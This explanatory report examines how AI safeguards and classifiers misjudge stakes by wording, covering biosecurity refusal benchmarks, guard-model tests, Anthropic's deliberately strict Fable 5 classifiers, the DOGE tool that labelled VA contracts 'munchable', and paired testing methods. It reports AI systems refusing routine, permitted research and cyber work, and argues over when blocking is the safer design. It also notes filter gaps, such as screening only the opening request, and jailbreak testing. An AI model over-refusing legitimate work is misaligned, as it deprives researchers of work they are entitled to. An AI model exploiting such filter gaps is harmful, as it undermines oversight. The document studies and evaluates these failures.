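These are the same two mismatches as in the coffee machine and dialysis filter examples. The researchers ran each task three times on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They tested some models in two agent programs, for a total of 16 model-program combinations. Depending on the combination, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threats. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than threats. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates for both.

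In most combinations, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, for instance, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. The model never processes a request that the filter blocks.

The higher refusal rate for routine work is partly due to the test's design. The specialists chose routine tasks with alarming terms and kept such terms out of the threats, so any filter that gives some weight to words would tend to refuse more routine tasks than threats. In real traffic, dangerous requests may often contain dangerous words. The results show that these safeguards fail on hard cases, but not that safeguards in everyday use block more good requests than bad ones. Wintermute and colleagues say that an ideal agent might refuse some of the routine tasks, because how much dual-use risk to accept depends on the developer's values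 and on who has access to the model.

The researchers found that combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many threats, with a correlation of 0.91, and they took this as a sign that the text of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. Differences in general strictness would produce the same correlation, since a low threshold for refusing raises both rates. Half of the 16 combinations used Claude models, which may have similar filters, so the correlation may rest on fewer than 16 independent cases.

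Filters may have missed some threats because they screened only the opening request, and the decisive material was in what the agent read later. If so, the fix is to screen that material too.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them only to accept or refuse it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the threats, compared with 13% when they were given the task to carry out. The researchers see this as preliminary evidence that reasoning about the biology can uncover hidden hazards. But in one of the two agent programs, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the routine tasks, compared with the 4% reported for ordinary requests, so the question may simply have made it more suspicious of every task.

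### The same task with a different protein

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set are meant to share the same task and differ only in biological risk. In one set, all three ask for a protein that binds to a target, which is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. In general, borderline targets come from organisms that require a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use targets are toxins or come from organisms under the strictest controls.

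The researchers put each request to 19 models five times in May 2026. They also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any well-designed safeguard should refuse. The table shows how often eight of the models refused.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
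| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

In RefusalBench, most of the stricter models refused more often when the target was more dangerous. This is compatible with the BioSecBench-Refusal results because the dangerous targets in RefusalBench also have alarming names. The dual-use request in the example above also describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US term for pathogens and toxins under special legal controls. A filter that recognized only such terms could do well on RefusalBench and badly on BioSecBench-Refusal.

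The three versions of the request also aren't perfectly matched. In that set, the benign version asks the model to "specify a protocol" and the dual-use one asks it to "outline a methodology". Weidener and colleagues checked that the three versions had similar lengths and that no technical keyword appeared at only one risk level, but the name and description of the target have to differ.

The four Claude models in the study refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Pathogen names can't explain these refusals, because the benign requests concerned human proteins. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguard responds to how directly someone could use the result, which would make it a crude policy about consequences. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a reaction to keywords, because they didn't test paraphrases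 and "design an enzyme" could itself be a cue.

A high refusal rate is poor evidence of good judgment. Weidener and colleagues compared models by subtracting the refusal rate for benign requests from the rate for dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, at 79 percentage points. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, more than any other model, so its difference was only 4 points.

This score is based on the assumption that a model should refuse the dual-use requests, which is debatable. A protein that binds to a toxin could become a treatment for poisoning, and the requests still have a legitimate research context. Gemini 3.1 Pro's difference is only 13 points, but it rises to 92 if the openly harmful requests replace the dual-use ones. A developer that wanted to support legitimate research on dangerous organisms might be satisfied with that result. However, Gemini also gave partial,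 hedged answers to 64% of the dual-use requests, and the researchers did not assess how dangerous those answers were.

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use requests stayed at 100%. Of the 23 requests that only Opus 4.7 usually refused, 21 concerned human proteins. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, and on these requests the stricter safeguard produced more false alarms and almost no benefit. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request in the test, so the test could not have shown an improvement, and the change might have caught other kinds of dangerous requests.

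### Guard models tested on their own

LatchBio, one of the companies behind BioSecBench-Refusal, published a smaller test in August 2026 of guard models without the rest of a provider's system. It used 33 of the threats and 40 of the routine tasks, with the supporting material pasted into the text so the guards had the same information an agent would. Each guard classified every task three times, and the majority result counted. The table gives results for four of the six guards.

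| Guard model | Threats flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold shown | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 had the best result, catching 25 of the 33 threats, but it flagged 47 of the 73 tasks. Flagging 47 tasks at random would catch about 21 of the threats.

On average, Shieldstral rated the routine tasks as riskier than the threats (0.072 versus 0.005), and its highest score went to a routine request for tools to edit the genome of *Salmonella*. Its AUROC was 0.41. With so few tasks, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.28 to 0.54, so the ranking may have been random rather than reversed. A different threshold wouldn't help in either case, because lowering it enough to catch more threats would flag at least as large a share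 of the routine tasks.

LatchBio suspects that the guards reacted to the names of diseases. The routine tasks that most guards refused included a test for Ebola, a study of a virus that causes meningitis, and work on a gene drive (a genetic change designed to spread through a mosquito population) against malaria. LatchBio did not test this explanation by rewriting the tasks without the names, so it remains a plausible guess.

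The guards' category labels are stronger evidence that they failed to recognize what the tasks involved. Llama Guard applied its weapons category, which includes biological weapons, to routine work 34 times and to threats only three times. It flagged the threats mainly as "code interpreter abuse", apparently because they contained code or data. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria project "sexual content". A guard that catches a threat for an irrelevant reason may miss the next one, so the 76% figure probably overstates how well Llama Guard recognizes biological danger.

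Other causes contributed to the errors. Four of the six guards received no biosecurity policy and had to use their own general categories, and only Llama Guard's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. The guards also had no tools, while a human specialist would probably use software to examine the material. WildGuard sometimes responded to long stretches of genetic data by repeating the same phrase instead of giving a verdict.

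gpt-oss-safeguard did receive a biosecurity policy, but in its written reasoning it still concluded that the work was harmless in 84% of its trials on threats. In one example, it classified the task as normal and legitimate based on appearance, without doing the analysis that would have revealed the hazard. This is a surface-similarity mistake, at least if the guard was capable of that analysis.

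However, the guard correctly classified the malaria gene drive task as defensive. It flagged the task anyway because LatchBio's policy exempted defensive work only if it gave no meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and the guard classified a specific engineering design as meaningful help. The policy's wording may have contributed to this false alarm as much as the guard did.

More reasoning did not reliably improve the verdicts. gpt-oss-safeguard wrote more when it flagged a task, whether or not the flag was correct. On threats, its correct answers had a median of 343 words of reasoning and its wrong answers had 141. On routine tasks, where flagging was the mistake, its correct answers had 202 words and its wrong answers had 321.

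### Claude Fable 5's deliberate safety margin

Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that caused many false alarms. In 2025, the company had been trying to block only the most harmful misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. By June 2026, it was no longer certain that this was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research.

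Fable 5's classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the system told users when this happened. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Anthropic later said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

The argument for doing so is that a user whose harmless question goes to the weaker model still usually gets an answer, while a single success by someone developing a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. When the rules require the classifier to block a harmless request, the block results from this caution, not from the classifier misreading the request.

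The safeguards affected biologists more than the published average suggests. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all users. If 2% of sessions were about biology, the safeguards could divert every one of them and the average could still be below 5%. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, might not answer either, since it was among the strict Opus models in BioSecBench-Refusal.

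In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, developed new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should notice the difference mainly in everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means, and in clinical and educational work.

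Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, so some of the earlier false alarms may have come from misjudgment as well as policy. It doesn't give separate figures for the two causes. It says the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but doesn't report what share of them either version blocks. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

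The 85% fall is described differently in two sources. In the August announcement, it covers all biology-related fallbacks, while in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published the following month, it covers only harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, fallbacks overall could have fallen by less than 85%.

The revised classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless because they are close to dual-use work. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin. The classifier also still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

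### What false alarms cost researchers

A refusal can do more damage in automated research than in a conversation. An AI agent that designs a protein may have to predict its structure, propose changes and simulate the result. If the model refuses one of these steps, the whole process stops. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

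They also complain that, in their own work, one provider's model would give a useful answer to a request that another provider's model flatly refused the same week, even on tasks that biologists consider routine. Their employer, Applied Scientific Intelligence, therefore has a practical interest in the question, but the wide spread of refusal rates in RefusalBench supports the complaint. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

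### Cybersecurity defenders

Developers of security safeguards face the same trade-off. In Anthropic's tests at the June launch, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. One outside partner found that the model complied with none of its direct requests for harmful help, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. These tests measured missed threats, and a safeguard can pass them by blocking a lot of legitimate work.

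In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative enough to "block most cyber work". The safeguards also interrupted tasks that were not about security research. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the model scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

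The safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, interrupt users of the programming tool Claude Code about 60% less often per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change, as Anthropic now lets the model look for flaws in software, though not write programs that exploit them. Blocking a request to find a flaw could be correct under the old rules and a false alarm under the new ones, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean that the classifier has become more accurate. Fable 5.1 still sends several dual-use tasks to Opus models, including penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

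### Access for verified users

The purpose of a dual-use request often depends on who sent it, but a user's claim about who they are is weak evidence because anyone can type it. For a sample of 36 RefusalBench requests, Weidener and colleagues told the models that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. The two Claude models in this experiment still refused every borderline and dual-use request, which may frustrate real researchers.

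Verification programmes are meant to establish the missing fact outside the conversation. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organizations Anthropic has vetted. Life scientists and security teams apply through separate programmes, and the one for security teams has had three levels of access since October. OpenAI has described a similar programme for selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, and says it considers their biosafety and security controls.

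The newest Claude models keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) confirms that Fable still has strong safeguards in both fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is only a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance, because it is averaged over the whole test and the loss in biology could be much larger.

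Verification helps most when a request is ambiguous, as with a vaccine team that needs to grow a pathogen. It does little for a student or independent scientist who has no institution to apply through. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organizations could use it. A vetted organization may employ someone with harmful aims, so providers still have to monitor verified users. Verification also does not help the public classifier recognize a dangerous request that sounds routine.

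## What goes wrong when AI sorts contracts, products and incidents by importance or legal risk?

Contracts, product descriptions and incident reports mostly use dry language, even when a lot depends on them. If a system sorts them by wording, its most serious mistakes are likely to be failures to flag critical cases.

### The tool that labelled contracts "munchable"

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than 9 million people and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA had about 76,000, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day.

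Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, started work on March 17 at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. He had no experience in government or health care. The next day, he wrote a tool that used a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the Department of Veterans Affairs could supposedly do without them. ProPublica obtained the code and results, and reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. A missed critical case here is an essential contract labelled munchable.

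The tool worked in four steps:

1. The program cut each document to its first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted ten details from this text, such as the vendor, the purpose and the total value. It was told to write "Not found" for anything missing.
3. In a second request, the model read the same 10,000 characters along with a long list of criteria, then labelled the contract and gave a reason.
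4. Lavingia passed the list to VA employees, with the munchable contracts at the top.

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the criteria, which sort contracts into levels by their distance from patients. Level 0 is direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 is necessary consultants whose work VA employees can't take over. The model had to leave both unflagged. It had to flag anything at Level 2 or beyond, which the prompt describes as "multiple layers removed from veterans care", and any service that VA employees could easily provide.

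Longer lists followed, which required the model to spare the supply of medicines and artificial limbs, the maintenance of critical medical equipment, and 17 kinds of audit and inspection. They also required it to flag "soft services", including data management, recruitment and administrative consulting.

### Distance from the patient as a surface cue

The levels rank importance by closeness to a patient. Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica reporters, said in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* that the tool had a "baked-in assumption" that only people like bedside nurses are directly involved in care. Closeness is only a surface cue. By this standard, the carbon filter that protects dialysis patients is also remote from patient care, because it only cleans water.

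The model applied the cue faithfully, and nearly every reason it gave for flagging a contract included some form of the phrase "direct patient care". For example, it flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices, in one case because the connection was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is true, and the label is defensible under the prompt's rules, but the rules included no check on what would happen if the service stopped. A more capable model that followed the same instructions could easily have made the same mistake.

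Some of the rules also contradict each other. The prompt tells the model to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment but to flag "healthcare technology management", the hospital profession that maintains medical equipment. A contract to service a patient monitor could fit either description, so its label might depend on which term the contract used. One of the flagged contracts the VA later cancelled was for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments.

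The prompt also lists "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services" as munchable. These are standard terms for the work of a cancer registry, which records patients' diagnoses, treatment and survival, but they sound like office chores. ProPublica separately reported that DOGE had marked a cancer registry contract "for immediate termination", but did not say whether the tool had flagged it. If the tool did flag such contracts, the person who wrote the list may have made the surface-similarity mistake before the model processed any of them.

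In another case, the model itself seems to have made the mistake. It described a contract as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but flagged it as a soft service. The prompt explicitly exempted audits of medical billing, and ProPublica's account suggests the contract was for such an audit. If so, the model had the decisive fact and an instruction that covered it, but gave more weight to the contract's resemblance to administrative work. ChatGPT Health made a similar error when it mentioned the asthma patient's dangerous test result but still advised waiting.

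### Missing text and invented values

Other errors had little to do with surface similarity. One flagged contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. The contract describes the lifts as "critical safety devices", and the prompt exempts maintenance of critical equipment, so the label was wrong even by the tool's own rules.

The model had written "Not found" for every detail of this contract. It then reasoned that there was no evidence of a clinical purpose, assumed the services were administrative and labelled the contract munchable. The sentence about safety devices probably wasn't in the text it received, or the program failed to read it. In either case, the model didn't underrate a danger it had identified. The design error was letting the model label a contract after finding no details, when the tool could have set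 such contracts aside for a person to review.

The 10,000-character limit made this kind of error more likely, because the opening pages of a government contract contain little detail about the work. OpenAI's models at the time could accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. A newer model could fix this problem, but the criteria would still be flawed.

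Even a contract's full text wouldn't have been enough to determine whether VA employees could take over the service. That depends on who works at the hospital, what else they have to do and whether the VA can hire more people. Yet the model gave the reason that VA employees could do the work for about a third of the contracts it flagged. Lavingia told ProPublica that he didn't want cuts that would force the VA to hire people, "which currently they can't do because there's a hiring freeze", but the prompt doesn't mention the freeze.

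The tool also got the value of many contracts badly wrong. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000. Some errors arose because the model had an outdated version of the contract, and others because it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in public databases, so the tool didn't need a language model to find them. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

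These inflated values are extraction errors and aren't evidence of how the model judged stakes. They could have affected some labels, because the model was instructed to flag maintenance contracts that seemed overpriced. But a contract's size isn't part of the main criteria, so the model would probably have labeled the internet service munchable at any price.

### Corrections in one direction

The prompt includes three "clarifications based on past analysis errors". Each is an instruction to flag something the model had previously left unflagged, such as extensions to renovation contracts. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found no clarification about an essential contract that the tool had wrongly flagged.

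Correcting only one kind of error is much like lowering a threshold without checking the false positive rate. Each change probably caught more contracts that DOGE considered wasteful, but it may also have caught more essential ones, and nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone counted those. ProPublica's examples show that the tool made serious mistakes, but not what share of the 2,000 labels were wrong.

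Lavingia published the code in late March, and some contractors then wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts from being cut. Publishing the code let outsiders find its flaws, but contractors could also see which words mattered. A company that put "direct patient care" on its first page might have avoided the label without changing what it did for patients.

### Human review and actual cancellations

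Lavingia said that no contract was terminated "without human review" and that he would never recommend simply doing what his code suggested. The VA said that its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. If reviewers had enough time and knowledge, a wrong label might have wasted only a few minutes of their time.

Earlier reviews appear to have been rushed. The VA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published an investigation of the cancellations in September 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions on February 21, 2025, and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval and report back. Some offices didn't finish in time, and a VA director told investigators that department advisers and DOGE representatives ordered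 the terminations to go ahead anyway. An internal email from the same period limited staff's justifications for keeping a contract to 255 characters.

Both episodes took place before Lavingia wrote his tool, so they don't show how carefully staff checked its list. But even careful reviewers may have repeated the tool's mistakes, because the VA gave them a questionnaire with nearly the same criteria as the prompt. It asked whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, required skills the VA couldn't hire, or was just administrative support. A reviewer who relied on these criteria could also have concluded that a hospital can manage without the internet.

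By June 2025, ProPublica had found at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the VA had cancelled. Besides the gene sequencer contract, they included contracts for analyzing blood samples for a research project, measuring and improving nursing care, and providing social media tools to recruit nurses, the last of which ProPublica added later. Two dozen is only about 1% of the flagged contracts, but the true number may be higher because the VA had not published a reliable list of its cancellations. It's also unclear whether the label led to any of these cancellations, since officials may have chosen some of the same contracts for other reasons.

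The larger totals include many cancellations that the tool had no part in. The VA began cancelling 585 contracts in early March 2025, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025). The tool didn't exist until about two weeks later, so it can't have selected those contracts, even though some news coverage describes it together with the roughly 600 cancellations.

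Two senators requested the inspector general's investigation in a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025). Democratic committee staff had looked at more than 650 contracts cancelled between January 20 and May 30 and judged that most were for services to veterans or critical operations. These included four for cancer registries and more than 150 for work such as quality of care and medical oversight. The senators asked the inspector general to examine whether the cancellations would harm veterans, which the VA denied. They also asked about the role of AI, including which of the contracts Lavingia had identified were later terminated.

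The investigation found far fewer cancellations than the VA had reported. Of the 2,210 contract actions reviewed, the VA ended 435 contracts, worth about $1.1 billion. The department had initially put the value at $120.9 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. In some cases the VA ended only part of a contract, according to Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*.

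Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the department generally followed the rules for terminating contracts. But an agency can follow all of those rules and still end a contract that patients depend on. The totals also don't separate contracts the tool flagged from the rest, so they can't show how much harm its labels did.

### Risk classes in the EU AI Act

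Lavingia improvised his categories in a day, but even carefully drafted legal categories can be hard to apply from a description. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems and imposes few duties or none on most others. A company has to work out which class each of its products belongs to, and might ask a language model for help.

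Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs an independent safety assessment under other EU laws. A system is also high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications or evaluating candidates during recruitment.

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act allows this when the system does one of the following:

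- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already done
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Under the Act, which uses the definition in EU data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

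Suppose a company sells two recruitment tools with these descriptions:

- "Sorts the contents of applicants' CVs for recruiters"
- "Sorts applicants' CVs for recruiters"

The first copies each applicant's education and previous jobs into a standard template. The second ranks the applicants by their predicted job performance.

| Question | Reformatting tool | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is it intended for recruitment? | Yes | Yes |
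| Could one of the four exceptions fit? | Yes, it performs a narrow procedural task | Perhaps, if it only prepares a recruiter's decision |
| Does it profile people? | No | Yes |
| Is it high-risk? | No | Yes |

The ranking tool is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV and makes the final decision, because profiling rules out all four exceptions. The reformatting tool handles the same personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone. Its maker still has to document why it isn't high-risk.

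A classifier that relied on words such as "applicants", "CVs" and "recruiters" would give both tools the same label, which would be wrong for one of them. If it labelled both high-risk, the company would do unnecessary paperwork for the reformatting tool. If it labelled both low-risk, the ranking tool could reach employers without the required checks on its data, accuracy and human oversight, and might unfairly reject qualified people.

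A wrong answer about this pair wouldn't always be a surface-similarity mistake. The second description would also fit a program that files CVs in alphabetical order, which doesn't profile anyone, so a classifier that sees only that line can't tell whether the system profiles people, which is the decisive fact. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a fair test would give the classifier those documents too.

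Lawyers could also disagree about some products. If the reformatting tool added a short summary of each applicant's most relevant strengths, choosing those strengths could count as rearranging the CV or as evaluating the applicant.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems with uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment tools, to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028. The delay does not change why the ranking tool is high-risk.

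### Medical software and batteries

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices classifies software partly by the harm that could result. Under its Rule 11, software that monitors a bodily process normally belongs to class IIa, a medium-risk class. It moves up to class IIb if it monitors a vital sign and a change could put the patient in immediate danger. Two programs might both "display the patient's heart rate". If a doctor uses one to review last month's readings and nurses use the other to watch patients in intensive care, the second needs the higher class because a patient could come to harm while the nurses are relying on it.

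Similar mistakes can happen with shipping codes. International air transport rules use the code UN 3480 for lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own and UN 3481 for those inside equipment. A wireless speaker counts as equipment. A power bank looks much the same, with a plastic case, charging port and lights, but it counts as a battery because its purpose is to power other devices. Airlines generally can't carry batteries shipped on their own as cargo on passenger planes, because battery fires are very hard to put out. A classifier that grouped the power bank with other small electronics could approve it as cargo on a passenger plane.

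These examples show how the mistake could happen but don't measure how often AI systems make it. A useful test would report results for each class and count how often a system chose too low a class.

### Deaths filed under milder categories

A classifier can also learn to underrate danger when the people who labelled its training data underrated it. The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Whoever files a report, usually the manufacturer, chooses a category such as death, injury or malfunction, and describes the event in a free-text narrative.

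Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, searched the narratives of adverse event reports for terms associated with a patient's death and read a sample of them. They estimated that 23% of the reports in which a patient had died, about 31,500, were in a category other than death. The category matters because the FDA has to review every report filed as a death, but not every report in the other categories.

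Some of these labels may be defensible, since a very ill patient can die for reasons unrelated to the device. Under the FDA's reporting rules, reporters must judge whether a device may have caused or contributed to a death, and people can disagree about that. But a classifier trained on the categories as filed will learn the reporters' choices, including any mistakes.

The damage depends on which reports are misfiled. As an invented example, suppose a database contains 1,000 reports of deaths that a device helped to cause, and reporters put 23% of them in a milder category. Suppose also that reports are much more likely to be misfiled if they begin with an equipment fault and mention the death only at the end.

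| How the narrative is written | Reports | Filed as a death | Filed as something milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with the death | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Begins with the fault and ends with the death | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **770** | **230** |

A model trained on these reports can lower its loss by giving the first kind a 95% chance of being a death and the second kind a 5% chance, because those are the proportions in the labels. With a 50% threshold, it will label all 800 of the first kind as deaths and miss all 200 of the second, so its true recall is 80%.

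An ordinary test would hide this, because a developer who tested the model on other reports from the same database would use the filed categories as the correct answers. The model would seem to catch 760 of every 770 deaths, a recall of almost 99%. The test would count 190 of the model's 200 real misses as correct, and would treat 40 correctly recognized deaths as false alarms.

If reporters had made the same number of mistakes at random, the model would instead give each of these reports a 77% chance of being a death and label all 1,000 correctly, doing better than the people who filed them. The overall figure of 23% therefore isn't enough to predict what a model trained on the database would learn. A developer would need to know which kinds of deaths people file wrongly, and that requires someone to read the narratives and label them again.

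The VA's lists of cancelled contracts have a similar problem. In July 2025, the department told Congress that it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts. The inspector general found that the real number was 366, according to Bureaucracy Times. Most of the others were supply orders that had ended normally, including orders for artificial limbs, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps. One official told investigators that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

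This wasn't a surface-similarity mistake, because nobody had mistaken a wheelchair ramp for a wasteful consulting contract. But if a developer used the July list to teach a new tool which contracts the VA had chosen to cancel, nearly four out of five examples would be wrong, and the tool could learn to classify contracts for artificial limbs as expendable.

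## How can testers find these mistakes?

In most real items, the wording matches the stakes, so a classifier that relies on wording can do well on a random sample of past work. To find its mistakes, a tester needs to use items whose wording doesn't match their stakes, or search the items that the classifier labeled as not safety-critical.

### Paired tests in two directions

Paired tests change either the stakes or the wording of an input, and testers can score each kind separately. If the tester changes one fact that alters the stakes, the two inputs have different correct labels, and the system passes only if it labels both correctly. The stakes score is the share of these pairs that the system passes.

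When a tester changes only the wording, the system passes if it keeps the same label. The wording score is the share of these pairs of original and reworded versions that the system passes.

The table shows both scores for three imaginary systems on five versions of the carbon filter order. One system labels everything routine, one responds only to tone, and one flags any order containing the word "dialysis". The drinking fountain is low-stakes because dialysis patients can safely drink chlorinated water.

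| Order | Correct label | Always "routine" | Tone only | Keyword "dialysis" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Replace the carbon filter, office water cooler" | Routine | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| 2. "Replace the carbon filter, dialysis unit" | Critical | Routine | Routine | Critical |
| 3. "Carbon filter in office water cooler DEAD!! Replace!!" | Routine | Routine | Critical | Routine |
| 4. "Carbon filter in dialysis unit DEAD!! Replace!!" | Critical | Routine | Critical | Critical |
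| 5. "Replace the carbon filter, drinking fountain in dialysis waiting room" | Routine | Routine | Routine | Critical |
| **Stakes score** (pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 2–5) | | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Wording score** (pairs 1–3 and 2–4) | | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The system that labels everything routine gets a perfect wording score, so the wording score means little without the stakes score. The keyword system fails only the pair with the drinking fountain, so a tester who hadn't thought to include that pair would have given the system a perfect score.

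The stakes score counts pairs because scoring single items can give a model credit even when it doesn't tell the two items in a pair apart. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 124 pairs of requests, each with a risky request and a similar harmless one. The model answered both requests in 59 pairs, refused both in 43, and refused only the risky one in 22. That made 146 of its 248 responses right, or 59%, but a model that treats both requests in every pair alike would score 50%, because it always gets exactly one of them right. Minerva-7B got both requests right in 18% of the pairs.

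A label can also change when the input hasn't, because some models answer the same question differently each time. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) ran ten models five times on the same 352 cases. Seven models gave identical answers in every run, but MedGemma-4B-PT did so in fewer than 4% of cases. If this model's answer changed after a tester reworded a message, the rewording probably wouldn't be the main cause. Testers should therefore repeat the unchanged input before rewording it.

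### Contrast sets and CheckList

Two papers from 2020 established this kind of testing for language software. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) address the problem of accidental patterns in test collections. For example, one collection tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in its examples where the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can use such words to get the right answers without comparing the sentences.

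Gardner and colleagues' remedy is the contrast set, a group of small edits to one test item that usually change the correct answer. If a caption says that two dogs in a picture are face to face, an expert might change "two" to "three". A model earns credit only if it answers every item in the set correctly, the same rule the stakes score uses. The team wrote contrast sets for ten collections, and models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. One person produced roughly 1,000 examples in about a week. The team recommends writing the edits without checking how a model responds, since otherwise the test reflects that one model's quirks.

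They also point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can prove that a model draws the line in the wrong place, but not that it draws the line correctly, because nobody can write every relevant variation.

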